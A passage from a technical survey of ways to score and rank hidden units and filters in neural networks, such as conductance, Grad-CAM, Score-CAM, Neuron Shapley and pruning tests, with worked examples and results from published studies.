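where the sum runs over the input features. Each term is the part of feature i's integrated-gradients score that passes through the unit. In the small network with baseline (0, 0), h1 is active along the whole line and h2 only from α = 0.4 onwards, so the terms are as follows.

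| | Through h1 | Through h2 | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 6 | −3.6 | 2.4 |
| x2 | 4 | −2.4 | 1.6 |
| Conductance | 10 | −6 | 4 |

The rows add up to the integrated-gradients scores and the columns to the conductances. x1 pushes the output up by 6 through one unit and down by 3.6 through the other, which the input scores alone can't show.

The next table compares the five measures on both examples, with zero as the baseline. The last column gives the computation needed to score every unit in a network on one input, where m is the number of points on the line.

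| Measure | h1, h2 | h in z = min(h, 1) | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 5, 3 | 2 | One forward run |
| Gradient times activation | 10, −6 | 0 | One forward run and one backward pass |
| Internal influence | 2, −2 | 0.5 | m forward runs and m backward passes |
| Conductance | 10, −6 | 1 | m forward runs and m backward passes |
| Ablation | 10, −6 | 1 | One run per unit, plus the original run |

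Dhamdhere and colleagues criticise internal influence because its sign can be wrong. If h = −x and the output equals h, then moving x from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 0 to −1. The conductance of h is −1, but its internal influence is +1. The objection is fair if the score is meant to measure how much h contributed to the change in output, but +1 is correct as a sensitivity because raising h would raise the output.

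Conductance satisfies completeness within each layer. Every layer accounts for the same total, so adding conductances across nine layers would count the output nine times. Completeness holds only if every route from the input to the output passes through the layer. In a residual network such as ResNet-50, shortcut connections carry part of the signal around some convolutional layers, so the filters in those layers account for only part of the output.

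### One score for a whole feature map

Each unit in these formulas is a single position in a feature map, so a 14 by 14 map has 196 units. To score the filter, Dhamdhere and colleagues add up the conductances at all positions. Gradient times activation can be summed the same way. Both sums have the same units of measurement as the target, and the conductance sums also preserve completeness. Ablation doesn't need a sum because it switches off the filter at every position at once.

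Adding up a filter's scores across positions discards where the filter acted, and positive and negative scores can cancel. Suppose a filter for fur has an activation of 1 on a dog and 1 on a rug, and the slopes of the "beagle" logit at these two positions are 3 and −3. The filter's summed score is 0. If the layers above are roughly linear, ablating the filter also changes almost nothing, so 0 is a good estimate of the effect of removing it. But the network still uses fur, because the filter raises the logit at the dog and lowers it at the rug. Reporting the positive and negative sums separately, here 3 and −3, shows both effects.

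Lo, Cohen and Ding avoid cancellation in *Prediction Gradients for Feature Extraction and Analysis from Convolutional Neural Networks* by taking the square root of the sum of the squared gradients over the map. The fur filter then scores about 4.2. This score shows that the filter matters somewhere, but not in which direction. It also grows with the size of the map. With the same gradient at every position, a map of 3,025 positions scores about nine times as high as one of 36.

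The scores were still useful for finding important filters in the researchers' small face-recognition network, which had 23 feature maps and had to tell 15 people apart. The researchers ranked the maps separately for each of five people. When they switched off the ten highest-ranked maps for any one of the five, the network failed almost completely on all faces. When they switched off the ten lowest-ranked maps instead, its error stayed below 25 percent.

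Effects also cancel between filters, so a modest logit can come from large opposing effects. To measure this in a network that classifies the sentiment of reviews, Dhamdhere and colleagues divided the absolute value of the summed ablation scores by the sum of the scores' absolute values. The ratio is 1 if all the scores have the same sign. For most of 100 inputs it was far below 1. In the small network it is |10 − 6| / (10 + 6) = 0.25.

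### Removing filters from GoogLeNet

Dhamdhere and colleagues were the first to compare these measures on a large network, the image classifier GoogLeNet. They scored 5,484 filters across nine groups of layers for their influence on the logit of the predicted class, using 100 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, they took the ten filters with the highest conductance and ablated them one at a time by setting each filter's bias to minus infinity, so that its ReLU always output zero. They repeated this for the other measures and calculated the correlation between each measure's scores and the drops in the logit. They ran a similar test on the sentiment network, which has 256 filters.

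| Measure | Correlation with ablation, GoogLeNet | Correlation with ablation, sentiment network |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Internal influence | 0.487 | −0.43 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |

Activation barely predicted the effect of removing a filter. Internal influence predicted it moderately well for photographs, but its scores for text were negatively correlated with the effect. Dhamdhere and colleagues attribute the negative correlation to the terms that internal influence leaves out. One of these terms is the list of numbers that represents each word, most of which were negative.

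They also removed high-conductance filters together until the network changed its prediction. This took 3.7 filters on average and 16 at most, and only three of the 100 photographs needed more than ten. Removing the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the prediction for only five photographs, probably because a filter can have a steep slope but an activation near zero, so removing it changes little.

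The small number of filters is striking in a network with thousands, but it doesn't show that the other 5,480 contributed little. Changing a prediction only requires the leading logit to fall below the runner-up, so when the two are close, one moderately important filter may be enough. Dhamdhere and colleagues also don't report how many filters it takes with gradient times activation, so the figure doesn't show that conductance finds the shortest list.

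The correlations are also limited because they cover only the filters that scored highest on each image, and those filters differ between measures. They provide little evidence about whether a low score is reliable.

### Why the ablation test favours gradient times activation

Gradient times activation had the highest correlation in both networks, but Dhamdhere and colleagues regard this as an artefact of the test. Ablating one filter and taking its gradient both measure the effect of changing that filter while the others stay at their full activations. Gradient times activation therefore matches the ablation effect exactly unless removing the filter takes the network past a point where the slope changes, such as the threshold of a later ReLU. The sentiment network has little computation above the filters, which may be why the correlation reached 0.99 there.

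Conductance differs from ablation because all the filters change together as the input moves away from the baseline. The difference is largest when filters are redundant. Suppose the target is min(h1 + h2, 4) and both activations rise from 0 at the baseline to 4 at the input. As with redundant inputs, both ablation scores are 0, and so is gradient times activation for each filter. The conductances are 2 and 2, because both filters contributed while the output was rising. Conductance would score poorly on an ablation test here, although 2 and 2 is a reasonable way to divide an output of 4.

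Setting filters to zero gives gradient times activation a second advantage over conductance. Many filters are active even on a black image because of their biases. If a filter's activation is 2 on the black baseline and 5 on the photograph, setting it to zero removes 5 units, the same amount that gradient times activation counts. Conductance counts only the increase of 3. Returning the filter to its baseline activation instead of zero removes this mismatch.

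A high correlation with single-filter ablation therefore shows that a score predicts how the output changes when one filter is removed. For that purpose alone, gradient times activation is a good first estimate, and one can check it by ablating the top filters. Conductance is more useful for dividing the whole change in output among the filters. Dhamdhere and colleagues left the ablation test out of the version of their conductance paper published in 2019. They kept a test of whether high-scoring filters help to identify a class, and added a mathematical argument for conductance.

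### A cheaper way to compute conductance

Dhamdhere and colleagues limited their ablation experiment to 100 photographs because their software needed several extra gradient operations to compute conductance. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, found a shortcut. The conductance formula contains the sum Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂h/∂xᵢ. By the chain rule, this sum is the rate at which the unit's activation changes as α increases. The formula therefore reduces to

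conductance = ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂h) · (dh/dα) dα.

This is the path version of integrated gradients, applied to the hidden layer instead of the input. Shrikumar and colleagues call it neuron integrated gradients. To compute it, one runs the network on n + 1 equally spaced images x₀, x₁, …, xₙ from the baseline to the input and adds up

Σ (slope of f with respect to h at xₖ) · (h at xₖ − h at xₖ₋₁)

over k = 1 to n. One backward pass per step gives the slopes for every unit in the layer. In the small network the slopes are always 2 and −2, so even a single step gives exactly 10 and −6, whereas integrated gradients on the inputs needed several. The shortcut doesn't show how much of a unit's conductance came from each pixel, so it can't replace the full formula when one wants to map a filter's contribution back onto the image. *Model Specific Task Similarity for Vision Language Model Selection via Layer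 Conductance* (2026) uses the shortened formula with Captum, a standard software library for attribution.

The path through the hidden layer must follow the activations that the intermediate images actually produce. A straight line between the first and last activations can give a different answer. Dhamdhere and colleagues show this with the product x1·x2, for which integrated gradients from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives each input one half. Suppose that a hidden layer computes h1 = x1² and h2 = x2, and the output is √h1 · h2. Each hidden unit depends on only one input, so it should have the same score as that input. Following the actual activations gives one half each. A straight line through the hidden layer gives h1 one third and h2 two thirds. (The paper gives 2/3 for h1 because its integral omits a factor of one half.)

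Shrikumar and Kundaje had also helped develop DeepLIFT, which scores hidden units as it works back from the output to the input. In the small network, its scores for h1 and h2 are also 10 and −6. Shrikumar and colleagues compared the two methods on a classifier of handwritten digits, using a black image as the baseline. In each convolutional layer, they took the 10 percent of neurons whose activations differed most from the baseline and reset them all to their baseline activations at once. They then compared the change in the output with the sum of the neurons' scores. The table gives the mean absolute error and the running time.

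| Method | Error, first layer | Error, second layer | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron integrated gradients, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 | 564 |
| Gradient times difference from baseline | 457.3 | 255.3 | 14 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule only | 454.4 | 255.1 | 14 |
| DeepLIFT, default rules | 422.2 | 145.7 | 15 |

The default version of DeepLIFT, which uses the RevealCancel rule in the fully connected layers, was clearly the best in the second layer. Without that rule, its advantage almost disappeared. Neuron integrated gradients had the same error or more when the number of steps was increased to 100, so too few steps did not cause the error. The difference in running time is partly due to the software, since the code for neuron integrated gradients processed one image at a time.

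Gradient times difference from baseline, (h − h′) · ∂f/∂h, did as well as neuron integrated gradients here. Researchers who use the same estimate on language models call it attribution patching. Shrikumar and colleagues warn against generalising from this result, because the estimate fails when units saturate. They also don't recommend DeepLIFT in every case, because it can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function in different ways.

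### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM is much better known than any of these measures, although most people use it to explain images rather than filters. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, start with the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. Filter k gets a weight equal to the average slope of the class logit over the Z positions of its map Aᵏ:

αₖ = (1/Z) · Σ ∂f/∂Aᵏ(i, j).

The heatmap is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero:

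heatmap = ReLU(Σ αₖ · Aᵏ).

This takes one forward pass through the network and a backward pass through only the layers above the chosen one. For the classifier VGG16, the result is a 14 by 14 grid of values, which is then enlarged to the size of the image.

The weight αₖ measures how sensitive the logit is to the filter, not how much the filter contributes to it. Grad-CAM multiplies this weight by the activations to make the heatmap, but averaging the slopes first can distort the result. For example, if a map has two positions with activations of 4 and 0 and slopes of 0 and 2, gradient times activation is zero at both. The average slope is 1, so Grad-CAM adds 4 to the heatmap at the first position, even though the slope there is 0.

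The distortion disappears in networks that average each map over all positions and feed the averages into a single linear layer, because every position in a map has the same slope. Removing filter k lowers the logit by exactly the filter's weight in the linear layer times its average activation, so the effect can be calculated without running the ablation. Class activation mapping (CAM), the earlier method that Grad-CAM generalises, works only on networks of this kind and uses the linear layer's weights directly. Slopes vary more between positions in layers further from the output, which is probably one reason why Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM distinguished classes less well in the earlier layers of a ResNet.

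Selvaraju and colleagues discard negative values because they want to show evidence for the class, and negative regions probably belong to other classes. Without this step, the heatmaps sometimes covered more than the intended object and located it less accurately. The step makes the heatmap clearer but removes information about filters like h2. Such a filter can only darken areas that other filters have brightened, and where its effect dominates, the heatmap is blank.

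### Replacing the gradient with a removal test

In *Score-CAM*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) object that Grad-CAM's weights can be misleading. In one example, they enlarged three feature maps to the size of the photograph and used each as a mask. The map highlighting the animal's head had the highest Grad-CAM weight, but keeping only that region raised the class score the least, a problem they call false confidence.

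Score-CAM uses each filter's feature map as a mask to set that filter's weight. It enlarges the map to the size of the image, rescales its values to between 0 and 1, multiplies the image by the result and runs the network on the masked image. The filter's raw score is the class score for the masked image minus the class score for a baseline image. A softmax over all the filters turns the raw scores into weights that add up to 1. The last convolutional layer of VGG16 has 512 filters, so one heatmap takes more than 512 runs.

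The softmax makes every weight positive. Raw scores of 2, 0 and −2 become weights of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, so a filter whose region lowers the class score still brightens the heatmap a little.

A deeper problem with using Score-CAM to score filters is that it never changes a filter. It hides parts of the image, as RISE does, and uses the feature map only to choose which parts. A filter that responds to dogs' faces would get a high weight even if all its connections to later layers were zero, because showing the face alone produces a high score for "dog". The weight measures the importance of the region where the filter is active, but the network may be using that region through other filters.

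Score-CAM's heatmap also depends on the scale of each filter's activations, which is arbitrary. Multiplying a filter's weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged. The mask stays the same too, so Score-CAM gives the filter the same weight. But that weight now multiplies activations ten times as large, so the filter contributes ten times as much to the heatmap. In Grad-CAM, the slope falls by a factor of ten, which cancels the increase in the activations.

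*Ablation-CAM* (Desai and Ramaswamy, 2020) switches off one feature map at a time and uses the effect on the class score to set that map's weight. The weight therefore comes from testing the filter directly, but, as with other ablation methods, it can understate a filter's importance when other filters carry the same information. Desai and Ramaswamy report that the resulting heatmaps are better than Grad-CAM's in both measurements and human judgements.

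Wang and colleagues tested Score-CAM on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They multiplied each photograph by its heatmap, with half the pixels blanked out, and measured how the class score changed. The average drop was 31.5 percent with Score-CAM and 47.8 percent with Grad-CAM. The score rose for 30.6 percent of the photographs with Score-CAM and 19.6 percent with Grad-CAM. The result shows that Score-CAM finds regions that produce a high score on their own. Its weights already measure nearly the same thing, so the test favours it, much as single-filter ablation favours gradient times activation.

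### How the methods compare now

Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, review 57 papers on this family of methods. Most of the methods use the same weighted sum of feature maps and differ in how they set the weights or which layer they take the maps from. The review covers several responses to Grad-CAM's weaknesses:

- LayerCAM keeps the positive slope at each position instead of averaging over the map, which also makes earlier, more detailed layers usable.
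- Integrated Grad-CAM adds up gradients along a path to deal with saturation.
- LIFT-CAM uses DeepLIFT to approximate each feature map's Shapley value.
- Ablation-CAM++ groups the feature maps so that fewer ablations are necessary.
- ReciproCAM hides positions in the feature maps instead of parts of the image, and ran 148 times faster than Score-CAM.

Eshghi and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM and similar methods are still the fastest and most convenient for a first look. Methods that avoid gradients or estimate contributions often find the evidence or the object better, but they take more computation or are more complicated. In one comparison on ImageNet, LIFT-CAM put the largest share of its heatmap inside the box around the object, and Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM also did better than Grad-CAM. In another, newer methods did not consistently beat older ones. No weighting method was best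 on faithfulness, detail and computation together. The review suggests using gradients where they are reliable and switching to removal only where they are uncertain or inconsistent.

These comparisons are based on the finished heatmap. A good heatmap doesn't show that the filter weights are right, because many different sets of weights can produce nearly the same heatmap when several filters respond to the same object. A list of the filters behind a prediction is therefore better scored by conductance or ablation than by the weights from a heatmap method.

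Some newer methods do produce signed scores for filters. *NObSP* (Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez, 2026) uses 1,000 to 5,000 calibration images to estimate how much each channel contributes to a class. Scoring a new image then takes one forward pass and no backward pass. The scores separate the channels that support the class from those that count against it, but Caicedo and colleagues set the negative contributions to zero in the heatmap to compare it with Grad-CAM. They leave maps of the negative evidence to future work.

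## Ranking filters over a dataset and finding what they respond to

One can find which filters a network relies on for a class or a whole dataset by scoring the filters on many images and combining the scores. The common ways of combining scores can rank the same filters differently.

### From scores per image to a ranking

Suppose three filters have these scores on ten images. Filter A adds 1 to the target in every image. Filter B adds 3 in the first five images and subtracts 3 in the other five. Filter C adds 10 in the last image and nothing in the rest.

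| Filter | Mean | Mean absolute value | Share of images where it ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 40% |
| B | 0 | 3 | 50% |
| C | 1 | 1 | 10% |

B's positive and negative effects cancel in the mean, so B seems unimportant. The mean absolute value avoids this but loses the direction of the effects. Neither average distinguishes A, which always helps a little, from C, which matters a lot in one image. Counting how often each filter ranks first does separate A from C, but it ignores the size of the scores, and a filter that always came second would get zero. All three summaries use the same scores, so they are easy to report together.

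How much a filter's positive and negative scores cancel in the mean depends on the network. Dhamdhere and colleagues computed the conductance of 256 filters in their sentiment network on about 4,000 sentences. Almost every filter supported only positive or only negative sentiment, so averaging its scores cancels little.

Images with large logits also tend to have large scores, so a plain average gives more weight to confident predictions. *Pruning by Explaining* (Yeom, Seegerer et al., 2019) avoids this by starting LRP's backward pass with a relevance of 1 instead of the logit, so the total relevance to be divided is the same for every image.

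A class average is only useful if the network uses much the same units for different images of the class. Leino and colleagues tested this on five ImageNet classes with the classifier VGG16 by switching off units in the first fully connected layer, starting with the most influential. Using a single ranking averaged over the class lowered the output almost as fast as using a separate ranking for each image. For pixels, the averaged ranking was clearly worse.

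### Class experts

If a few units hold most of the information a network uses to recognize a class, the network should still recognize that class without the others. Leino and colleagues ranked the 4,096 units of the same layer by their average influence on a class, kept some with the most positive influence and some with the most negative, and set the rest to zero. They call the result an expert and use it only to classify whether an image belongs to the class.

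The table gives each version's recall, the share of the class's images it recognized. Precision, the share of positive answers that were right, was 1.0 throughout.

| Class | Original network | Expert chosen by influence | Expert chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Bonnet | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Park bench | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Sloth bear | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
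| Pelican | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

The best experts chosen by influence used less than a quarter of the units, and as few as 1 percent of the units were enough to match the original network. Experts chosen by activation needed at least half of the units to match it, and recognized nothing when they used about 1 percent.

The comparison with activation is good evidence for ranking by influence. The comparison with the original network is harder to interpret, because Leino and colleagues tried many combinations of units and kept those with the best recall. Removing units that support rival classes probably also helps the experts. An expert's success shows that the selected units are enough to recognize the class, but it doesn't show that the original network used only those units, because the expert makes different decisions from the original network.

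### Choosing filters for a new classifier

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested class rankings by training new classifiers on the top filters. They used four sets of five ImageNet labels: one of dog breeds, one of boats and ships, and two chosen at random. For each label, they scored GoogLeNet's filters on about 30 images and combined the scores. For each set, they trained a linear classifier on only the filters with the highest combined score for any of the five labels. They then tested it on about 20 other images per label, where guessing would be right 20 percent of the time.

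| Ranking method | 5 filters | 10 filters | 15 filters | 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 46.5% | 48.5% | 55.8% | 60.5% |
| Internal influence | 48.5% | 62.2% | 71.4% | 72.5% |
| Gradient times activation | 56.9% | 76.0% | 79.7% | 84.4% |
| Conductance | 68.9% | 81.6% | 86.0% | 87.8% |

Conductance did best on this test, whereas gradient times activation had agreed best with single-filter ablation. Its advantage was largest with five filters and shrank to about three percentage points with 20. The test measures how well the filters predict the label, which is not quite the same as how much GoogLeNet's output depends on them. A filter could separate meerkats from toasters well even if the "meerkat" logit hardly depended on it.

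### Neuron Shapley

One can also measure each filter's effect on the performance of the whole network, instead of averaging scores for single images. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) takes any performance measure V, such as accuracy, and gives each filter its Shapley value, which is the average change in V when the filter joins a random set of the other filters. To remove a filter, the method fixes its output at its average over a set of validation images, so that the next layer still receives a typical signal. The method needs no gradients, and it accounts for interactions between filters in different layers.

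Exact values are out of reach for thousands of filters, so Ghorbani and Zou estimate them as follows:

1. Put all the filters in a random order, remove them one at a time and record how much V drops at each step. A filter's average drop over many orders estimates its Shapley value.
2. Stop each pass when V falls below a threshold, and count the remaining drops as zero.
3. Keep a confidence interval for each filter. To find the top k filters, continue sampling only those whose interval contains the current k-th largest value.

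The last step treats the task as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must decide which slot machines to keep playing. In a face classifier with 2,976 filters, this cut the number of samples from around 100,000 per filter to fewer than 10,000 for most filters. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.988 with the ranking from plain sampling. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) uses the same approach in networks that learn one task after another.

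Stopping early reduced the computation by about another factor of ten, which suggests that accuracy usually collapsed once roughly a tenth of the filters had been removed. A filter can only get credit if it is removed before the collapse. In a large network, the scores therefore mostly reflect removals from a nearly complete network, even though the Shapley formula covers sets of every size.

In *Neuron ranking*, Adamczewski and Park (2019) suggest the opposite shortcut of evaluating only small sets of filters to rank those within one layer. They also tried an unrelated method that freezes the network's weights and learns a multiplier for each filter, with the multipliers in a layer adding up to 1. The two methods gave very similar rankings on small image classifiers, which is some evidence that the rankings don't depend entirely on the formula.

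Ghorbani and Zou used Neuron Shapley to rank the 17,216 filters of the image classifier Inception-v3 by their effect on ImageNet accuracy. Removing the top 10 lowered accuracy from 74 to 38 percent, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8 percent. Removing 20 random filters did not change accuracy. Accuracy fell to chance after the top 30 were removed, while a ranking by conductance needed about twice as many removals to reach that level. This test favours Neuron Shapley because its scores are averages of the changes in accuracy when filters are removed.

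Many of the top filters are in early layers, and every later layer depends on their output, so the damage from removing 30 of them doesn't show that the other 17,186 are unimportant. The damage also depends on how the network was trained. Ghorbani and Zou retrained the face classifier while randomly switching off half of its filters at each step. Removing the top filters then did less damage, although removing 30 still ruined the network's performance.

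The ranking also depends on the choice of V:

- **One class:** With V set to the share of a class's images that the network recognizes, they looked for filters that mattered to that class but not to overall accuracy. Removing the top 40 nearly destroyed recognition of zebras, for example, and left overall accuracy intact.
- **Fairness:** The face classifier predicted gender and was much less accurate for Black women. With V set to accuracy on a dataset balanced by race and gender, removing the filters with the most negative values raised accuracy for Black women from 54.7 to 81.9 percent. The same dataset served to choose the filters and to measure the gain, so the gain on other faces could be smaller.
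- **Adversarial attacks:** These are tiny changes to an image that make the network misclassify it. Removing the 16 filters that most helped an attack on Inception-v3 cut its success rate from nearly 100 to 0.1 percent, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 74 to 67 percent. A new attack designed for the altered network would still work.

The filter rankings for accuracy and for adversarial attacks had a correlation of only 0.3.

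### Finding groups of filters that act together

A ranking lists filters one by one, but a network may recognize a class through a combination of them. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) introduced CODEC, a method for finding such combinations, in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*. They ran all 50,000 ImageNet validation images through the classifier ResNet-50 and scored every channel in 16 layers. They computed the scores with integrated gradients extended to hidden layers, using ten steps and the top logit as the target. They then summed the scores over all positions to get one contribution per channel for each image. The computation took about four hours on one graphics processor.

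They measured how concentrated the contributions were using the Hoyer index. For n channels with contributions c, it is

sparsity = (√n − Σ|cᵢ| / √Σcᵢ²) / (√n − 1).

If four channels contribute 1 each, their sparsity is 0. If they contribute 3, 1, 0 and 0, it is about 0.74, and if a single channel contributes everything, it is 1. In ResNet-50, contributions were sparser than activations in every layer and became sparser with depth. Many channels are therefore active on an image without contributing much to the top logit.

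Melander and colleagues also summed each channel's positive and negative contributions separately. In early layers, channels with large positive totals also tended to have large negative ones, so the same filter raised the logit in some places and lowered it in others. This link weakened with depth. Summing a filter's scores over the whole map therefore probably hides more cancellation in early layers than in late ones.

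To find groups of channels, they used a sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder is a small network that learns to reproduce its input from an internal code, and a sparse one may use only a few elements of the code for any one input. Here the input is the list c of channel contributions for one image. The encoder turns it into a list of loadings z and sets every loading below a threshold to zero. The autoencoder then reconstructs the contributions as

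ĉ = D·z,

and training adjusts the encoder and D to minimise the squared difference between c and ĉ. Each column of D is a mode, a group of channels with a weight for each. For example, suppose that one mode is (2, 1, 0, 0) and another is (0, 1, 3, 0). If an image has a loading of 1 on both, the reconstruction is (2, 2, 3, 0). The second channel belongs to both modes, so one filter can have different partners in different images.

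The standard version had three times as many modes as channels and explained 85 percent of the variance in the contributions on average. Changing the random seed or the strength of the sparsity penalty made little difference, but the results were less stable when there were only as many modes as channels. The autoencoder received only positive contributions, so a filter that lowers the output, like h2 in the small network from the first section, would never appear in a mode.

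The autoencoder was trained without class labels, yet many of its modes were active mainly on images of one class. Contribution modes matched classes better than single channels or modes from an autoencoder trained on activations did, especially in the middle layers.

Melander and colleagues then tested the modes by ablation, either removing the top channels of each class's best-matching mode or keeping only those channels. Removing 2 percent of the channels, chosen from the two modes that best matched the black widow spider, greatly reduced accuracy on that class and barely affected others. A network that kept only the selected channels could recognize black widows and nothing else. Across ImageNet classes, fewer channels had to be removed to stop the network from recognizing a class when they were chosen using contribution modes rather than activation modes. Contribution modes became much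 more effective between the sixth and seventh blocks. These comparisons don't show how much the autoencoder adds to a simple ranking of channels by their average contribution to the class.

The results were weaker in a vision transformer. Activation modes matched the classes more closely than contribution modes did, but when Melander and colleagues ablated activation modes in the deeper half of the network's main stream, performance fell more on the other classes than on the intended one. So a group of units can be a very good indicator of a class without supporting that class's output.

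### Pruning as a test of filter scores

Pruning removes filters to make a network smaller and faster. It also tests the bottom of a ranking, because removing filters with low scores should cost little accuracy. Yeom and colleagues compared four ways of choosing which filters to remove:

- **Weight:** the size of the filter's weights, which doesn't depend on any image.
- **Gradient:** the size of the gradient.
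- **Taylor:** a first-order estimate of how much the loss, the error that training minimises, would change without the filter. It is gradient times activation with the loss as the target.
- **LRP:** the filter's total relevance under the z⁺ rule.

They removed 5 percent of the filters at a time and retrained the network briefly after each step. The table shows the final accuracy on three tasks: classifying scenes, flowers and the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset.

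| Network and task | Filters removed | Unpruned | Weight | Gradient | Taylor | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, scenes | 55% | 88.6% | 82.1% | 82.7% | 83.0% | 84.0% |
| VGG-16, flowers | 70% | 82.3% | 71.8% | 70.5% | 72.1% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50, scenes | 55% | 88.3% | 80.2% | 78.7% | 80.3% | 85.4% |
| ResNet-50, flowers | 70% | 77.8% | 51.9% | 54.0% | 58.6% | 76.8% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 30% | 93.6% | 93.4% | 92.8% | 93.2% | 93.2% |

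LRP did slightly better than the other methods in VGG-16 and much better in ResNet-50 when more than half of the filters were removed. The choice of method hardly mattered when only 30 percent were removed.

The gaps were wider without retraining. Yeom and colleagues pruned networks for a task with only three random ImageNet classes, computing the scores from ten images per class. At the pruning level where the methods differed most, LRP was ahead of Taylor by 9.6 percentage points in VGG-16 and by 51.8 in ResNet-50. These results support using LRP to find filters that a narrow task doesn't need. They provide less evidence about filters that lower a logit, such as h2 in the small network, because the z⁺ rule ignores negative contributions.

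### Why a filter that mattered can still be prunable

Retraining changes what a pruning test measures. Suppose that filters a and b respond identically, but the logit depends on a with a weight of 2 and on b with a weight of 0. Removing a lowers the logit by twice its activation. A little retraining can then raise b's weight to 2 and restore the output completely, so a would appear unnecessary even though the original network relied on it entirely. The original network's dependence on a filter therefore has to be measured before retraining, because accuracy afterwards shows only whether the remaining filters can learn to replace it.

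Even when a network isn't retrained after pruning, successful pruning doesn't identify a unique set of unimportant units. Yeom and colleagues removed 1,000 of the 3,000 hidden neurons in networks trained on simple two-dimensional data. Choosing neurons by LRP or by weight size preserved the networks' decisions about equally well. But only 25 to 42 percent of the neurons removed by one method were also removed by the other, and two random selections would overlap by about 33 percent.

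### Scoring a filter at two points in a residual block

In a residual network, a filter's score also depends on where one measures it. Each block's convolutions compute an update, and a skip connection adds the block's input to this update. One can score the convolutional output alone or the sum passed to the next block.

Ngorima, Helberg and Davel (2026), in *REACH*, did both in a network that estimates how a radio signal changes on its way to or from a moving vehicle. The network has five blocks of 256 filters. They multiplied the absolute activation by the absolute gradient at each position and averaged the products over 500 signal recordings for each of six radio environments. Across all 1,280 filters, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.15, so they were essentially unrelated. The sum can be large because of what earlier blocks contributed, even when the current block's convolutions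 add almost nothing.

The choice of measurement also affects how much the environments appear to share filters. When filters were scored at the sum, 96 percent of the top 50 in each block were the same in all six environments. When they were scored at the convolutional output, only 45 percent were the same, and the environments fell into two families that used partly different filters.

Ngorima and colleagues then tested whether the scores could help choose which filters to keep. In each block, they kept the convolutional output of 96 filters, switched off the other 160 and retrained the network. The error rose by 0.18 decibels when they chose filters by weight size, 0.27 with Taylor, 0.37 at random and 0.49 with the scores at the sum. The scores did no better than a random choice, but this was not a fair test of filter scores in general. The network could compensate during retraining, and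 the scores were calculated at the sum, while the test removed only the convolutional output. The comparison didn't include the scores at the convolutional output.

The scores were more useful for deciding how many filters to keep. A filter counted as redundant if its score at the sum was in the lowest quarter in every environment, which was true of 18 percent. A network trained from scratch with 210 filters per block had an average error 0.16 decibels higher, which is within the variation between training runs. However, the scores may have contributed little to this result. When the rankings are nearly the same in every environment, this definition labels close to a quarter of the filters redundant, no matter how many the network needs.

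### Finding what a high-ranking filter detects

A ranking shows which filters to examine, but not what they detect. The simplest way to find out is to look at the images that activate a filter most strongly, as Zeiler and Fergus did. Ghorbani and Zou did this for Inception-v3's highest-ranked filters. They also generated images by starting from random pixels and adjusting them step by step to increase a filter's activation, a technique called feature visualization. Top filters in early layers responded to black or white areas and to vertical stripes, and those in later layers to colourful or crowded scenes. One of the top filters for "zebra" responded to diagonal stripes. Of two top filters for "dumbbell", one responded to dumbbell shapes and the other to people with visible arms, probably because photographs of dumbbells often include someone lifting them.

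A filter can activate strongly without affecting the output, so one can instead pick the images where its influence score is highest. Dhamdhere and colleagues used conductance as the score. In photographs from several classes, one GoogLeNet filter picked out glare and another picked out red regions. A filter that ranked high for "meerkat" also had high conductance for a titi, a small monkey, and a filter that ranked high for "cheeseburger" also had high conductance for a bagel. They applied the same approach to the sentiment network, where three filters had high conductance for the phrase "not good". Among 4,000 other sentences, the ones with high conductance for these filters mostly contained negations or weakened praise, though some were unrelated.

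Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, replaces this judgement by eye with a measurement. It uses a large set of images in which people have outlined objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. For each filter, it marks the positions where the activation is in the filter's top 0.5 percent over the whole dataset and enlarges these areas to the size of the image. It then compares them with the outlines of each concept:

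match = area that the filter and the concept share / area that either of them covers.

For example, if a filter's areas cover 100,000 pixels, dogs cover 300,000 and the two share 80,000, the match is 80,000 / 320,000 = 0.25. Bau and colleagues counted a filter as a detector for a concept if the match was above 0.04. The method can only find concepts that someone has outlined, and it ignores weaker activations. It also measures what activates a filter, not how the filter affects the output, so it works best after an influence score has shown that the filter matters.

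Mu, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptFlow*, try to trace named concepts from one layer to the next. They create an image of the pattern each filter has learned, overlay it on the input and use an attention module to match the result to a list of concepts. They draw a path between two concepts in filters of adjacent layers if the concepts rise and fall together across images, for example from "cornered shape" to "digit 7". They tested this on networks of three and five layers, with 21 and 49 concepts. The paths are only rank correlations, so two concepts that often occur in the same images could be linked even if no signal passed between the filters.

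### Tracing a filter's evidence through the network

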